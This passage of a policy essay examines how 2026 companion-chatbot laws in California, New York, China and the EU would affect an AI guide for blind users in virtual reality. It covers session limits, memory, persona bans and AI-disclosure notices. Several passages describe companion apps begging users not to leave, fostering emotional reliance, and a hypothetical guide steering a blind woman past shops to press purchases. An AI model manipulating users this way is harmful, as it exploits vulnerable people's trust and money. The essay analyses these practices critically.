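The newer rules for children restrict a guide's work much more. California's Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). From 1 July 2027, companion chatbots must by default limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and must not carry earlier conversations over into new ones. Only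 a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

Suppose a blind 15-year-old tours a virtual park with sighted friends. After an hour with Biscuit, her session ends and she loses the guide's descriptions and help finding her way, while her friends can stay as long as they like. She might be able to start a new session at once, because the law doesn't say how long a break must last, but after two hours she would have no guide until the next day. Adults could face the same limits, because a company that doesn't check ages must apply the child protections to everyone and may lift the time limits only for users it knows to be adults.

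A better rule would separate Biscuit's conversation from its other functions. When the hour was up, the jokes and small talk could stop while the descriptions and navigation carried on. Developers would have to build the two parts so that one could run without the other.

Memory raises a similar problem, and California handles it better than New York. Adam's Law makes an exception for information that identifies the user, keeps her safe or preserves her preferences, so Biscuit could remember that she wants every obstacle described. New York's law for minors prohibits using information about a child's health or personal matters that she gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. Read literally, the law would require a blind child to tell her guide on every visit that she is blind. The attorney general could issue regulations under the law to make clear that accessibility settings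 are allowed.

The New York law also bans replies suggesting that the system is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". If a child joked, as Maritza did, that her dog was hungry and on strike, a guide dog persona that whimpered in reply could break the law, although Collins and colleagues recommend that guides respond to this kind of play. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so a cautious company might offer children only the robot.

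New York's restrictions also affect adults. Before a company can offer an adult any of the restricted features, including a memory for personal matters, it must use an approved method to establish that she isn't a minor. At least one of the methods it offers must either work without government identification or keep her anonymous. A blind user may find that method harder to use than the guide itself if it requires her to centre her face in a camera frame.

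The trials described earlier support some of these restrictions better than others. Memory made little difference in the steering trial, and the link between heavy use and loneliness may not be causal. The evidence is better for restricting an AI's claims to have feelings, which were part of the friendlier manner that made goodbyes sadder in the steering trial. All of these participants were adults, though, and legislators may reasonably be more careful with children than these results would justify.

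When companies find a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the enacted text lets them choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. News reports have simplified this rule. Lecher, for example, writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. The difference matters for a teenager who is afraid of a parent's reaction.

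California also seems to have left a gap between its old rules and its new ones. Its first law requires a reminder at least every three hours, for users known to be minors, that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break. Adam's Law deletes this requirement without setting a date for the deletion, which would normally take effect on 1 January. The replacement doesn't begin until July, so neither law would require these reminders for six months in 2027.

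### Who may be asked to stay

The first California and New York laws don't directly address manipulation or dependence. Under them, Mia may beg an adult not to log off if its maker gives the required notices and has a protocol for self-harm. General consumer law may still apply. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

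When the user is a child, California and New York now restrict many of the tactics that companion apps have used at goodbyes. Adam's Law, in California, requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. New York bans emotional appeals and flattery. In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

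The ban on encouraging emotional reliance could be hard to apply to a guide. Biscuit would probably break it by telling a child, "You can always talk to me when you're sad". But "hold on to me, there are steps ahead" also encourages reliance, and may well comfort a frightened child. Courts should be able to tell the two remarks apart, because the second is about the steps.

China's authorities named dependence as a reason to regulate. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had grown more prominent before the measures took effect. Companies must assess the safety of a human-like service before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction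 Services*. They submit the results to the provincial cyberspace administration. An assessment before launch can identify a character that has been instructed to plead. Dependence takes months to develop, so the later assessment is more likely to reveal it. However, a specialised guide for blind people might never have enough users to require that later assessment.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults as well as children from manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system seriously distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The 2026 amendment added a separate ban on systems designed to generate sexual images of people without their consent.

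The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. A false promise might keep someone for another minute or two, but that lost time would be hard to call significant. A stronger case would be a guide that repeatedly took a blind woman past a virtual shop on the way to the exit and pressed her to buy things she couldn't afford. The guide would be exploiting her disability, because she can't see that there is a shorter route, and she would lose real money.

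### Does it help to hear that "this is an AI"?

Disclosure is the only duty that the American and European rules share, though its timing varies. New York's first law requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues. For adults, California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The EU requires people to be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious.

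If Biscuit appears as a talking dog or a creaking robot, it is unlikely to fool anyone, so California may not require a notice to adults. A human persona is more likely to mislead people because, in social VR, it would stand among figures controlled by real people, and a blind user couldn't see a label above its head. Visitors who spoke to it might also take it for her friend. New York's notice goes to the user, so it might not reach these visitors. California could require a notice if the guide would mislead anyone, including a visitor, but the law doesn't specify who must receive it.

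A notice most helps users who are mistaken or confused about what they are talking to. It also keeps companies from passing their chatbots off as human so easily. These are good reasons to require at least one clear notice, even if most users don't need it.

Many attached users already know they are talking to an AI, however, so the notice corrects no false belief. If they thank a guide out of habit or enjoy their companion as fiction, a reminder gives them no reason to stop.

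New York's notice must state that users are not communicating with a human, but this wording may also fail to address the belief that matters, which is that the AI is conscious. The friendlier versions in the steering trial slightly encouraged that belief. Someone who thinks Mia is a conscious machine can accept the notice and still worry just as much about hurting its feelings.

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies that told people once, at the start, what they were talking to. This made little difference to how people responded to von der Pütten and colleagues' animated figure, and Jessie still relieved loneliness. These results suggest that a single notice does little to spoil a conversation or prevent a bond. Repeated reminders could have different effects. Users might stop noticing them, or a reminder might prompt someone to call a friend. One that came just after a user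 had confided something painful might leave them feeling more alone.

Three hours is a long interval for catching any of these effects. A person could talk to Mia for two hours every morning and two hours every evening without either conversation reaching three hours. Under New York's rule, that person would hear the notice once a day, at the start, when they are least likely to have forgotten that Mia is an AI.

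For a blind user, the notice has to be spoken or work with her screen reader. New York allows notice in speech or in writing, but text that only appears visually in a headset would be useless to her. A spoken notice could drown out a friend's remark or a direction from the guide. Anyone else who heard it would also learn that she was using a guide, which Len and others wanted to keep private. These are design problems more than reasons to drop the rule. A few seconds of speech once a day, played only to her while she is standing still, would be a small interruption, but it would become a serious one if an overcautious company repeated the notice every few minutes.

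The guide could better use those few seconds to warn a blind user when a direction is uncertain, or to tell her plainly who stores what she says. She can act on that information, and even if she has known for a year that Biscuit is an AI, she may not know that it sometimes guesses which way the exit is. The EU's rules come closer to this in one respect. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* lists emotion recognition among the four subjects that Article 50 covers, so a guide that inferred sadness from a user's voice would normally have to come with a notice that it does so.

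An experiment could compare these options over two or three months. Researchers would randomly assign regular users of a guide, including blind people, to hear "this is an AI" once a day, to hear it every half hour, or to hear specific warnings about uncertain directions and stored data. The researchers would ask whether participants thought the guide was conscious, record how much time they spent with other people, and have the guide occasionally give a wrong direction in a safe virtual space to see who followed it. They should also count how many people switched the guide off because of the notices, because those people would also lose its descriptions of the park.
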